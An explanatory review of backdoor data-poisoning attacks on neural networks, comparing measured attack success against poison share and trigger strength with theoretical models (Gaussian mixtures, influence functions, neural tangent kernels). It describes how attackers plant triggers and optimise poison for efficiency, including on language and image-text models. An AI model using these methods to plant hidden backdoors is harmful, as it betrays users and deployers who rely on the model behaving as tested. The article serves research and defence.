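# Backdoor attacks on neural networks: what experiments report and how far theory explains it

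## What a backdoor attack is and what a theory of it must predict

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with a machine learning model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and then does what the attacker wants. The trigger can be a bright pixel in the corner of an image, a sticker on a road sign or a phrase in a text. The attacker usually plants the behaviour by altering part of the training data, and tests of the finished model on ordinary inputs don't reveal it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gave the attack its standard form on image classifiers, and experimenters have since planted backdoors in large language models.

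The attack is easy to run, but explaining it is hard. Mathematicians can find exact solutions only for models far simpler than the networks people attack: linear classifiers, kernel methods (which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples), and single artificial neurons. How much of what experimenters measure do these simple models predict?

### How poisoned data reaches the weights

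A neural network is a function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training begins with random weights $w_0$ and a loss $F$, which measures how far the network's outputs lie from the labels in the training data. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a small step the other way,

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta \nabla F(w_0),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and then repeats this many times. The loss is a sum over training examples, so the gradient is a sum as well, and each example adds its own small pull on the weights. Nothing in the procedure separates an honest example from a planted one.

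Data poisoning exploits this. The attacker inserts or alters training examples, and the victim's own training then produces the backdoor. In a basic attack, the attacker adds the trigger to ordinary examples and changes their labels to the target label, which is the one the model should give whenever the trigger appears. These examples are called relabelled poison. If the attacker leaves the labels unchanged and a human would still call them correct, the examples are called clean-label poison.

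A formula shows what the pull amounts to. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, give the poisoned examples a weight $\beta$ in the loss, so that $\beta = 0$ means no poison and $\beta = 1$ means full poison, and ask how the best weights $w^\star$ move as $\beta$ grows from zero:

$$\frac{\partial w^\star}{\partial \beta} = -H^{-1} g.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned examples, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the rest of the loss, which comes from the clean data and any penalty on large weights. The poisoned examples push the weights along $-g$, and the same push moves the weights further in directions that the clean data barely constrain. Statisticians call this kind of derivative an influence function. It describes the effect of the first small amount of poison at a well-behaved optimum, so for a deep network it is at best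 an approximation.

### The digit experiment

Gu and colleagues worked first with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their unpoisoned network, with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, classified 99.5% of test digits correctly. The simplest trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was always dark in the original images. They picked training images at random, made copies with the pixel switched on, gave the copies false labels, added them to the training set and retrained the network.

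In one set of attacks, Gu and colleagues tried to make a network label triggered images of one digit as another, and they tested all 90 possible pairs. Error on clean images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the unpoisoned network's, and in some cases was slightly lower. The network failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. A harder attack raised every digit's label by one whenever the trigger pixel was lit. The backdoored network then mislabeled 0.48% of clean images, against 0.50% for the unpoisoned one, and gave the shifted label on more than 99% of triggered images. The attack still worked when backdoored images made up only 10% of the training data.

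Retellings of *BadNets* often omit that the attacker is the company that trains the model for a customer, and may change anything about the training. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the number of images per step to get the training error to converge. Most theory assumes a weaker attacker. For instance, *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker who can corrupt only the data. The digit figures therefore slightly overstate what a theory of data poisoning alone should predict.

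### What a backdoor is not

The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, separates backdoors from two other kinds of poisoning. Availability poisoning degrades the model's performance overall. For example, an attacker can fill spam with ordinary words so that a filter trained on it blocks legitimate mail. The owner usually notices because the standard performance figures fall. Targeted poisoning changes the prediction on a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, such as a particular photograph. It needs no trigger and does not carry over to other photographs. A backdoor works on any input to which the attacker can add the trigger.

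*BadNets* mentions an earlier attack on collaborative training that falls outside its definition of a backdoor attack. An attacker who poisoned 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. These errors occurred on ordinary inputs, so a routine check on held-out data would have exposed the attack.

In an adversarial example attack, the attacker does not tamper with training but searches for a small change to an input that makes the finished model fail. NIST classifies these as evasion attacks. One way to distinguish them from backdoor attacks is to try the altered input on a model trained without poisoned data. An adversarial example can make that model fail too, while a backdoor trigger should have no effect.

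### What experimenters measure

*Clean accuracy* is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. In the digit-to-digit attacks above, an error of at most 0.09% on triggered images means an ASR of at least 99.91%.

ASR is above zero even without a backdoor, because an unpoisoned model mistakes a few images for the target class. Including test images that already belong to the target class raises it more. If the test set has ten equally common classes and includes those images, an unpoisoned model scores about 10%. A success rate of 15% can therefore mean a weak backdoor if they were excluded, or almost none if they were included.

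Two quantities measure the attacker's effort. The *poison share* is the fraction of the training data that the attacker poisoned, and the *poison count* is the number of poisoned examples. A share of 1% in a training set of 50,000 images is a count of 500. In a training set of five million, the same 500 images are a share of only 0.01%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success on language models depends more on the count than on the share.

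*Trigger strength*, written $\alpha$, is how far the trigger moves an input, such as how bright a pixel is or how opaque an overlay is. It can differ between the training images and test time. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) treats the two strengths as separate quantities, because an attacker can freely choose the trigger in the training data but is limited at test time by, for example, the size of a sticker on a real stop sign.

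An attacker who poisons a smaller share of the training data needs a stronger trigger to reach the same ASR. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) defines the *budget curve* as the smallest trigger strength that reaches a given ASR at each poison share. A steep curve is better for the defender, because an attacker with little poison then needs a conspicuous trigger.

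### Two meanings of "gradient-based"

The phrase "gradient-based poisoning" has two easily confused meanings. In one, only the victim computes gradients. The attacker poisons the data with a fixed pattern and a false label, and the victim trains the backdoor into the weights by running gradient descent on that data. The attack in *BadNets* works this way.

In the other, the attacker computes gradients too. The attacker takes a model, works out how small changes to the content of a poisoned example would change what a network learns from it, and adjusts the example to produce crafted poison. NIST describes one version as a nested optimisation problem, in which the outer problem is choosing the poison and the inner problem is the victim's whole training run. Gradient alignment is one of the shortcuts for solving it. Crafted poison still has to act through the victim's training, so a theory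 of how to craft it needs a theory of how poison acts.

### The Gaussian mixture model of poisoning

The distribution of real images has no tractable formula, so theorists use clusters of points instead. Seddik and Seddik model each input as a vector $x$, equal to a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise with the same covariance $\Sigma$ for every cluster. The attacker picks a unit vector $v$ and a strength $\alpha$, shifts some examples of the source class by $\alpha v$, and flips their labels.

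| Cluster | Centre | Label in training | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, source class | $\mu$ | $+1$ | $(1-\pi)/2$ |
| Clean, target class | $-\mu$ | $-1$ | $1/2$ |
| Poisoned | $\mu + \alpha v$ | $-1$ | $\pi/2$ |

Take the simplest classifier, one that answers $+1$ when $w^\top x$ is positive and $-1$ otherwise. Write $\sigma = \sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}$ for the spread that the noise produces in $w^\top x$, and $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function. Then, for a test trigger as strong as the training trigger,

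$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \text{ASR} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{-\alpha\, w^\top v - w^\top \mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

Flynn and colleagues use the same expressions with the classes swapped and a separate test strength. As an invented example, suppose $w^\top\mu/\sigma = 2$, which gives a clean accuracy of 97.7%. If the weights ignore the trigger, $w^\top v = 0$ and the ASR is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, the same as the clean error rate. If training has tilted the weights so that $-\alpha\, w^\top v/\sigma = 4$, the ASR is $\Phi(2)$, or 97.7%, and clean accuracy is still 97.7%. The success rate is easy to calculate from the normal distribution once $w$ is known. The theory has to predict which $w$ training produces from a given share, strength and covariance, which is harder.

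If $v$ points partly towards $-\mu$, a large enough $\alpha$ moves an input across the decision boundary even of a classifier trained without poisoning. Seddik and Seddik do not count this as a backdoor, and they state their scaling laws for triggers that are at right angles to $\mu$ when distances are measured in units of the noise.

The model assumes that the trigger shifts every image by the same vector. This is exactly true of the bright pixel, because the corner is always dark and switching the pixel on always adds $\alpha v$, where $v$ picks out that pixel and $\alpha$ is its brightness. A Post-it note on a stop sign fits less well, because it covers whatever was behind it and the shift differs from picture to picture. The Gaussian clouds are a bigger simplification, since handwritten sevens do not form one round blob in pixel space. MNIST also has ten classes, while the model has two.

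There is also a trap in the symbol for the poison share, because papers count it differently. Take 50,000 training images in two equal classes and an announced share of 1%:

| Paper | What the share refers to | What 1% comes to |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Copies added, relative to the original set | 500 extra images in a set of 50,500 |
| Seddik and Seddik | The source class only | 250 images |
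| Flynn and colleagues | The full training set, all taken from one class | 500 images, or 2% of that class |
| Wang and colleagues | Each image of either class, with equal probability | About 500 images, about 250 of which already had the target label |

A factor of two shifts a budget curve sideways without changing its slope. The shift matters when someone compares one paper's theory with another paper's measurements. In the last row, half of the poisoned images carry the trigger with their true label.

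### Lazy training and feature learning

Linear classifiers would be a poor guide to neural networks if networks never behaved like them, but sometimes they do. Let $h(w)$ stand for a network's outputs as a function of its weights. Close to the starting weights $w_0$ a straight-line approximation holds,

$$\bar h(w) = h(w_0) + Dh(w_0)(w - w_0),$$

where $Dh$ is the derivative of the outputs with respect to the weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call training *lazy* when the real network and this approximation follow nearly the same path until training stops. In plain words, the network starts with a random stock of feature detectors, leaves them almost as they were, and learns only how to combine them. *Feature learning* is the other case, where the detectors themselves change to suit the data.

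Chizat and colleagues show that almost any model whose initial output is close to zero becomes lazy if one multiplies the output by a large enough constant, because tiny changes to the weights are then enough to fit the data. Lazy models are easier to analyze because they behave approximately like linear models, which theorists understand well. But when Chizat and colleagues pushed standard image networks into the lazy regime, performance fell to a level no better than some classical linear methods. They concluded that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of deep networks on hard tasks.

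*BadNets* contains a hint of feature learning. Gu and colleagues plotted the first-layer filters of their backdoored digit networks and found some that seemed dedicated to the trigger. In a later experiment with US traffic signs, they found no such filters, but they did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. This evidence comes from visual inspection, though, and a random filter that already responded to a bright corner could be mistaken for a learned one.

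### Three strengths of explanation

Mathematical results about backdoors come in different strengths, and it is easy to credit a weak one with the work of a strong one.

An existence result shows that some setting of the weights gives both high clean accuracy and high ASR. Gu and colleagues sketch such an argument, in which two copies of the digit classifier run side by side, one with its labels permuted, and a small detector switches to the permuted copy when it finds the trigger. Any network that can imitate this arrangement can contain a backdoor. But the argument does not show whether gradient descent will find such weights when 10% of the training set is poisoned. It is as compatible with an ASR of zero as with the 99% they measured, so it does not explain their result.

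A result about direction predicts whether the attack success rate (ASR) rises or falls when something else changes. Flynn and colleagues prove, for linear classifiers on the Gaussian mixture, that the learned response to the trigger grows and then shrinks as the training trigger gets stronger, which makes the ASR rise and then fall. They then measured the same rise and fall in ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on two classes of the photograph collection CIFAR-10 with 5% poison. This experiment tested the predicted direction, but the theory did not predict the height of the ResNet curve. Wang and colleagues' results are also mostly about direction. They identify the poison share, the size and direction of the trigger, and the distribution of clean data as the factors that determine the outcome. However, they count an attack as successful when its error stays within an unspecified constant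 factor of the clean model's, so their results cannot be converted into a percentage.

The most demanding kind of result predicts a size, or at least an exponent, that experiments can test and possibly refute. Seddik and Seddik derive budget curves of the form $\alpha \propto \pi^{-\gamma}$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger strength and $\pi$ is the poison share, with $\gamma = 1/2$ for a linear classifier and $\gamma = 1/4$ for a single neuron with a feature tuned to the trigger. If the attacker cuts the poison share by a factor of 100, the trigger must be ten times as strong for the linear classifier but only about 3.2 times as strong for the tuned neuron.

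Only results about direction and about size explain an observed success rate, and how much even they explain depends on where the agreement comes from. A theorem holds for the model in its assumptions. A simulation on Gaussian data tests the algebra and the approximations, while an experiment on a trained network tests whether the assumptions matter. The labels on a graph can hide this difference. Seddik and Seddik report that their exponents hold on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the training points for those fits were drawn from Gaussian distributions with the mean and covariance of the images, so the fits are simulations.

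## Attack success against poison share in image classifiers

ASR often rises along an S-shaped curve as the attacker adds poison. The first few poisoned images have almost no effect, most of the rise happens over a fairly narrow range of poison shares, and more poison beyond that range adds little. Hayase and Oh (2022), in *Few-shot Backdoor Attacks via Neural Tangent Kernels*, measured such a curve as a baseline for their own attack. They trained a convolutional network with about ten million weights to tell trucks from deer in 8,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added images of trucks with a small chequered patch, labelled "deer". Without poison, the network classified 6.2% of test trucks with the patch as deer. Ten poisoned images raised this to 9.8%, 30 to 20.6%, 100 to 73.4%, 300 to 94.3% and 1,000 to 98.5%. Most of the rise came between poison shares of about 0.4% and 3.6%.

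In other experiments, the attack success rate (ASR) rises steeply at a different poison share, in one case one dozens of times smaller. A theory that predicts ASR has to predict the share at which this rise occurs.

### Blended triggers on faces

Some of the oldest detailed measurements come from face recognition. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, gave the attacker less power than *BadNets* did. Their attacker could add images to the training set but knew neither the network nor the rest of the data. The trigger was a whole picture $k$, either a Hello Kitty cartoon or a pattern of random pixels, which they blended into a face $x$:

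$$\tilde x = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x.$$

This moves $x$ by $\alpha(k - x)$, which differs from face to face, so the fixed shift in the Gaussian mixture model only approximates it.

The attacked model was DeepID, a face recognition network trained from scratch on a dataset of about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. Each pass through the data drew 90 images per person, or 115,470 in all. The experiments used between 115 and 1,154 poisoned images, which is 0.1% to 1% of that number but only 0.02% to 0.2% of the full dataset. The poison is a much larger share of the target person's images, because every poisoned image carries that person's name and the average person has fewer than 500 real images.

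With the random pattern at strength 0.2 in both training and testing, 115 poisoned images gave an ASR of 53.7%, 230 gave 74.7%, 577 gave 75.0% and 1,154 gave 93.2%. Chen and colleagues counted a success only when the network assigned the target a probability above 0.85. The same networks would score at least as high if success only required the target to be the most probable class.

Attack success depends on the trigger as well as the number of poisoned images. In another test, Chen and colleagues blended a pair of glasses faintly into 57 training faces, then tested the model on faces with the glasses at full strength. Large purple sunglasses gave an ASR above 90%, while large black-framed reading glasses gave 7.25%. Chen and colleagues suspected that the sunglasses worked better because they cover more of the area around the eyes.

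Clean accuracy was 97.83% without poison and stayed above 97% in most of the blended attacks. It fell furthest, to 95.59%, with 1,154 images that carried the cartoon at a strength of only 0.02. These images are nearly ordinary faces with the wrong label, so they probably act partly as label noise.

### Sweeps across attacks and architectures

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because their datasets, networks and training settings differ. *BackdoorBench* (2024) runs 12 attacks with the same code at five poison shares (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 10%), on four image datasets and four architectures. On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer residual network and no defence, the attack success rate rose with the poison share in most cases.

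The choice of images to poison also matters when few are poisoned. At a share of 1%, random selection generally gave a higher ASR than selecting the images on which a clean model had the least confidence in the true label. At 10%, most selection methods gave similar results. ASR often varies widely between runs with random selection, so the result of a single run at a low share may be unreliable.

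If the owner later fine-tunes the model on a small clean dataset, ASR can first rise and then fall sharply as the poison share grows. *BackdoorBench* tentatively explains this using results from one attack. At 5% poison, the backdoored model already classified 99% of the clean fine-tuning images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to correct and barely changed the network. At 10%, the model classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network much more.

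A poison share of 1% can be too little to backdoor a transformer. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) applies the *BadNets* attack to three pre-trained vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The attack failed on the two smaller models at 1%, and the experimenters raised the share to 10%. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tests LLaVA-1.5, a model that answers questions about images, image triggers that did poorly at 1% reached consistently high ASR at about 5%, although performance on clean inputs fluctuated. A more elaborate trigger can work with less poison. *IU* (2026) reports an ASR of 75.4% at a share of 0.62%, using a barely visible trigger that the attacker had optimised on a different architecture from the victim's.

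Pre-training may partly explain the transformers' resistance. Hayase and Oh tried ordinary poison on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with two ImageNet classes, slot machines and terriers. When they trained the network from scratch, one poisoned image gave an ASR of 46% and ten gave 94%. When they started from a pre-trained network, one gave 0% and ten gave 74%. They had only 50 test images, so each counts for two percentage points, and the network trained from scratch had an ASR of 10% even without poison.

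### Image-text models

The smallest poison shares come from attacks on models that learn from image captions. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) attacked CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text. Contrastive training pulls the two networks' outputs together for an image and its own caption, and pushes them apart for mismatched pairs. The trained model can classify a photograph by finding the class description whose output is closest to the photograph's.

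Image-caption data has no labels for an attacker to change, so Carlini and Terzis paired images containing a small patch with captions about the target class. They used many different captions because training could otherwise fit the pairs by changing only the text network, not the image network. With 300 poisoned pairs among three million, a share of 0.01%, the model assigned about half of the images with the patch to the target class. They trained 32 models for each setting, and none had significantly lower clean accuracy than an unpoisoned model.

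These experiments took about 10,000 GPU hours, so further tests replaced ASR with a score that needs less compute. It measures how much more similar the image network's outputs are for two triggered photographs than for two ordinary ones, relative to the normal spread. The score was about 5 at a poison share of 0.01%, where ASR was about 50%, so a high score does not mean that the attack nearly always works.

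With 300 poisoned pairs, the score hardly changed as the training set grew from 50,000 pairs to three million, even though the poisoned share fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 poisoned pairs, the score stayed steady until the training set reached about a million pairs, then dropped. A model with one million weights never learned the backdoor. One with five million scored 5.4 in some runs and 0.3 in others, and one with 30 million always scored between 5.1 and 5.9.

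Carlini and Terzis were surprised to find that the better placement for the patch depended on the number of poisoned pairs. Below about 300 pairs, a patch always in the same corner worked better than patches at random positions. Above that number, random positions worked much better, and the patch then triggered the backdoor wherever it appeared. In some cases the backdoor worked when the model classified images directly but failed when the owner trained a separate linear classifier on the model's outputs. Carlini and Terzis had no explanation for this difference.

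The table compares the main results. For Chen and colleagues, the poison share is a fraction of the images drawn in one pass through the data.

| Experiment | Dataset | Network | Poison share | Poison count | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2017 | YouTube faces, random pattern at strength 0.2 | DeepID | 0.1% | 115 | 53.7% | 97.8% |
| | | | 0.5% | 577 | 75.0% | 97.7% |
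| | | | 1% | 1,154 | 93.2% | 97.7% |
| Carlini and Terzis, 2021 | Conceptual Captions | CLIP with ResNet-50 | 0.01% | 300 | about 50% | no significant loss |
| Hayase and Oh, 2022 | CIFAR-10, trucks and deer, patch | WideResNet-34-5 | 0.4% | 30 | 20.6% | above 92.6% |
| | | | 1.2% | 100 | 73.4% | above 92.6% |
| | | | 11% | 1,000 | 98.5% | above 92.6% |
| Cinà and colleagues, 2022 | Imagenette, ten classes | ResNet-18, 50 epochs | 5% | – | 52.6% | 97.4% |
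| | | | 15% | – | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| | | ResNet-50, 50 epochs | 5% | – | 80.7% | 98.8% |
| | | | 15% | – | 95.1% | 98.9% |
| *BackdoorBench*, 2024 | CIFAR-10 | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 0.1% to 10% | 50 to 5,000 | rises with share in most cases | 93.65% without poison |

At 5% poison, Cinà and colleagues' networks had a lower ASR than the others, but the attack was also harder. The trigger had to make the network classify images from each of the ten classes as the next class, so the network had to learn ten different responses to the trigger, each from a tenth of the poison.

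### Backdoor learning curves

Cinà and colleagues made one of the earliest attempts to explain such differences quantitatively. They plot the loss on triggered test images, $L_{\text{trig}}$, as the weight of the poison, $\beta$, goes from 0 to 1, and call the graph the *backdoor learning curve*. They measure the loss against the attacker's label, so an early drop in the curve means that the model learns the backdoor easily.

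Since the best weights start to move at the rate $-H^{-1}g$, the chain rule gives the slope at the start:

$$\left.\frac{dL_{\text{trig}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0} = -\,(\nabla_w L_{\text{trig}})^\top H^{-1} g.$$

Written out, this is a sum over pairs, and each term is the influence of one poisoned training image on one triggered test image. A pair contributes a lot when both images pull the weights in the same direction and the clean data leaves that direction free. Because the slope can take any size, Cinà and colleagues squeeze it into the range from $-1$ to $1$,

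$$\theta = -\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\left.\frac{dL_{\text{trig}}}{d\beta}\right|_{\beta=0}\right),$$

so that $\theta$ near 1 means fast learning and $\theta$ near 0 means none.

The bright corner pixel shows why regularisation, a penalty on large weights, protects a model. Suppose the victim is a logistic classifier, which is linear and outputs a probability, and the penalty is $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$. The pixel is dark in every clean image, so its weight doesn't affect the clean loss, and only the penalty restrains it. The penalty's curvature is $2\lambda$, so the weight starts to move at a rate of $-g/(2\lambda)$, where $g$ is now the poison's gradient for that one weight. For the same $g$, a penalty ten times as large makes the weight move a tenth as fast.

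Cinà and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of classes from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with 1,500 training images per pair. They used linear classifiers and a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, whose parameter $\gamma$ sets how fast similarity falls with distance. A small $\gamma$ forces a smooth, simple decision boundary. The curves dropped faster with a weaker penalty, a larger $\gamma$, more poison, or a trigger that was twice as wide or more visible. The loss on clean test images stayed almost constant as long as the classifier was flexible enough.

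Experiments on linear classifiers had to give each class its own trigger. A trigger adds the same amount to the score of every input in such a classifier, so one that makes it label sevens as ones also moves ones further from the boundary. Linear theories of backdoors therefore cannot describe the attack in *BadNets*, which used a single pixel to make a deep network classify every digit as the next one. That attack is possible because a deep network can respond to the same pixel differently on different digits.

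With some settings, the classifier was accurate on clean images but the backdoor failed. For the Gaussian kernel, these settings combined a strong penalty with a small $\gamma$. Cinà and colleagues argue that learning the backdoor as well as the ordinary task requires a more complicated decision function than such a model can form. To support this, they report that the weights of linear classifiers grew as $\beta$ rose. They also found that many of the seven training images with the most influence on a test prediction carried the trigger when the classifier was flexible, but not when it was heavily constrained.

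Models in the safe region are less accurate on clean data, and the region shrinks as the trigger gets bigger or more visible. The paper is inconsistent about where this region lies for linear classifiers. One sentence places it at weak regularisation, but the curves, the general conclusion and the corner-pixel calculation support strong regularisation.

On deep networks, the slope $\theta$ was a poor predictor of attack success. The exact derivative is unstable there, so Cinà and colleagues retrained with a small $\beta$ and measured how far the loss fell. For a ResNet-18 trained for 10 epochs, $\theta$ at $\beta = 0.01$ was 0.9955 with both 5% and 15% poison, but the ASR rose from 41.6% to 88.0%. The slope doesn't rank networks correctly either. With 5% poison, a ResNet-18 trained for 50 epochs had a higher $\theta$ than a ResNet-50 trained for 10 (0.9986 against 0.9965) but a lower ASR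 (52.6% against 72.0%).

Undoing the arctangent suggests why. For the ResNet-50 trained for 50 epochs on 5% poison, the loss on triggered images had already fallen by about 8 at $\beta = 0.01$, where the poison has a hundredth of its normal weight, compared with about 10 at $\beta = 1$. The average loss is also a poor guide to how many triggered images the model assigns to the attacker's class, which is what ASR measures.

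### Predicting ASR with the neural tangent kernel

Lazy training offers a way to predict ASR itself. If a network stays close to its starting weights $w_0$, a training step on one image changes the output on another in proportion to

$$K(x, x') = \nabla_w f(x; w_0)^\top\, \nabla_w f(x'; w_0),$$

where $f$ is the network's output. This measure of similarity is the *neural tangent kernel*. Two images are similar if they pull on the weights in the same way, whether or not they look alike. After training to the end with squared error, and with an initial output of zero, the prediction is

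$$f(x) = \sum_i a_i K(x_i, x), \qquad a = K(X,X)^{-1} y,$$

where $X$ holds the training images and $y$ their labels, $+1$ for the target class and $-1$ for the other. Each training image votes with a weight proportional to its similarity to $x$. To predict ASR, one includes the poisoned images with their false labels, calculates $f$ for every triggered test image and counts how many come out positive. Nobody has to train the network on the poison.

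With a single poisoned image $x_p$, the effect on a triggered test image $x_a$ has a short formula, which Hayase and Oh derive:

$$f_{\text{poisoned}}(x_a) - f_{\text{clean}}(x_a) = \frac{\tilde K(x_p, x_a)}{\tilde K(x_p, x_p)}\,\bigl(1 - f_{\text{clean}}(x_p)\bigr).$$

Here $\tilde K$ is the similarity that remains after subtracting whatever the clean training images account for. If the clean model outputs $-1$ for both images, the bracket is 2, and the prediction for $x_a$ flips when the ratio exceeds one half. A ratio of 0.8 moves the output from $-1$ to $0.6$, so the attack works on that image, while a ratio of 0.3 moves it only to $-0.4$, so the attack fails.

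When a poisoned image lies close to a clean training image, the formula's numerator is roughly proportional to the size of the trigger in the poisoned image and its denominator to the square of that size, so halving the training trigger roughly doubles the ratio. The model has to fit the false label exactly, and if only a faint pattern separates the poisoned image from the clean one, it can do so only by responding very strongly to that pattern. When Hayase and Oh optimised poisoned images against the kernel, the training triggers were indeed weaker than the test trigger, and weakest when there were fewest poisoned images.

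They then trained the truck-and-deer network on the optimised images. The trigger was a pattern of faint vertical stripes. An unpoisoned network scored 5.5%.

| Poisoned images | ASR of the kernel model | ASR of the network, same poison | ASR of the network, ordinary poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

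The kernel is a good tool for designing attacks, since 30 optimised images did about as well as 300 ordinary ones, which gave an ASR of 89.3%. Its predictions of ASR were less reliable, close at 30 images but off by 74 percentage points at one. This is a harsh test, because images optimised against the kernel also exploit its errors in approximating the network. The kernel might predict ASR better for ordinary poison, but Hayase and Oh give no kernel ASR for it. The 72.1% reported for ten optimised images is also hard to reconcile with another experiment in the paper, on how much of the training data the attacker needs to know, which gives 96.3% for ten images with full knowledge.

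The results in the table use a kernel from a network that Hayase and Oh had already trained to convergence on clean data. When they designed ten images with the kernel of the randomly initialised network instead, ASR on the real network fell to 11.3%. With the kernel of an infinitely wide network, it was 23.1%. Both of these kernels come from the theory of lazy training from random weights, and both attacks worked well on their own kernel models. The kernel that worked on the real network includes features learned from clean data, so the experiment supports a mixed account in which ordinary training shapes the features and the poison then acts on them roughly as it would in a kernel model.

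Hayase and Oh also asked why one image can influence so many others. They compared the tangent kernel with the Laplace kernel, under which similarity falls quickly with distance. In a three-dimensional toy dataset, one poisoned point flipped every triggered test point under the tangent kernel and only one under the Laplace kernel. On CIFAR-10, a single image gave the tangent kernel an ASR of 100%, while ten optimised images gave the Laplace kernel an ASR of 11%, even on training images. They conjecture that poisoned images also influence distant points in real networks, but the evidence comes from kernel models.

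The kernel formula is exact only for infinitely wide networks trained with squared error, whose kernel stays fixed throughout training. In a network of ordinary width, the kernel changes as the features change, which makes the prediction less accurate. Hayase and Oh also had to leave out batch normalisation, a standard component of image networks, because their software could not compute its kernel. The computation needed for a prediction grows with the cube of the number of training images, so going from their 8,000 photographs to the three million pairs of Carlini and Terzis would multiply it by about 50 million.

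## Trigger strength and trigger direction

Strengthening the trigger used in training can make the attack less effective. Flynn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on about 9,600 CIFAR-10 photographs of airplanes and automobiles. They poisoned 5% of the images, about 480 or one airplane in ten, by brightening a 2×2-pixel patch in the top left corner and relabelling the airplane as an automobile. They tried 20 training strengths between 0 and 1.5 but always tested at strength 0.5.

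Strength here means the length of the vector that the attacker adds to the image. The patch covers twelve numbers (four pixels in three colour channels), so a strength of 0.5 raises each number by 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a strength of 1.5 raises each by 0.43.

On average over 25 runs, ASR rose and then fell as the training trigger got stronger, while clean accuracy rose. Flynn and colleagues then fixed both strengths at 0.5 and varied the trigger's pattern. They used 20 eigenvectors of the photographs' covariance matrix as triggers. Each eigenvector is a pattern of pixels, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the photographs along that pattern. The attack worked best when this variance was low.

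### Why the attack success rate peaks

The explanation comes from a linear classifier trained on the Gaussian mixture. In Flynn and colleagues' version, the target class is centred at $\mu$ and the source class at $-\mu$. Multiplying each input by its training label gives a vector $z$. These vectors cluster around $\mu$ for clean examples of both classes and around $\alpha v - \mu$ for poisoned examples. The squared loss on an example is $\tfrac12(1 - w^\top z)^2$, so training pushes every score $w^\top z$ towards 1. A penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps the weights small.

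Two numbers describe what the classifier has learned: its alignment with the class difference, $a = w^\top\mu$, and its alignment with the trigger, $b = w^\top v$. The average score is $a$ for a clean example and $\alpha b - a$ for a poisoned one. In the simplest case, $\mu$ and $v$ are at right angles and are both eigenvectors of the covariance, with variance $s^2$ along the trigger. Setting the derivative of the loss along $v$ to zero gives

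$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\tau} + s^2\right) b = \phi\,\alpha\,\bigl[1 - (\alpha b - a)\bigr].$$

Here $\phi$ is the fraction of the whole training set that is poisoned. The constant $\tau$ corrects for finite data. It is close to 1 when there are far more examples than input dimensions, and it does not depend on the trigger strength.

The right-hand side is the pull of the poisoned examples, which is their share times the trigger strength times their remaining error. The left-hand side is the resistance, which comes from the penalty and from the variance of clean inputs along the trigger. Because of that variance, any weight in the trigger direction adds noise to the clean scores.

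A faint trigger pulls weakly on $b$ because $\alpha$ is small. With a strong trigger, the pull fades while $b$ is still small, because a small $b$ is enough to bring the score $\alpha b - a$ close to 1. The model therefore barely responds to a weaker trigger at test time.

Solving this equation together with the matching one for $a$ gives

$$b = \frac{A\alpha}{B + C\alpha^2},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are positive and do not depend on $\alpha$. The derivative is zero when $\alpha^2 = B/C$, so $b$ has a single peak there. For example, with $B = 1$ and $C = 1/4$ the peak is at $\alpha = 2$, where $b = A$. At $\alpha = 8$ the alignment is $8A/17$, or 47% of the peak. A training trigger of strength 0.5 gives exactly the same alignment as one of strength 8.

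The attack success rate (ASR) is $\Phi\bigl((\alpha_{\text{test}}\, b - a)/\sigma\bigr)$, where $\sigma$ is again the spread of the scores. With the test strength fixed, ASR rises and falls mainly with $b$. If the attacker uses the same strength $\alpha$ in training and at test, ASR depends on the product $\alpha b = A\alpha^2/(B + C\alpha^2)$, which always increases with $\alpha$. A stronger trigger can therefore lower the ASR only when the attacker strengthens it in training and not at test.

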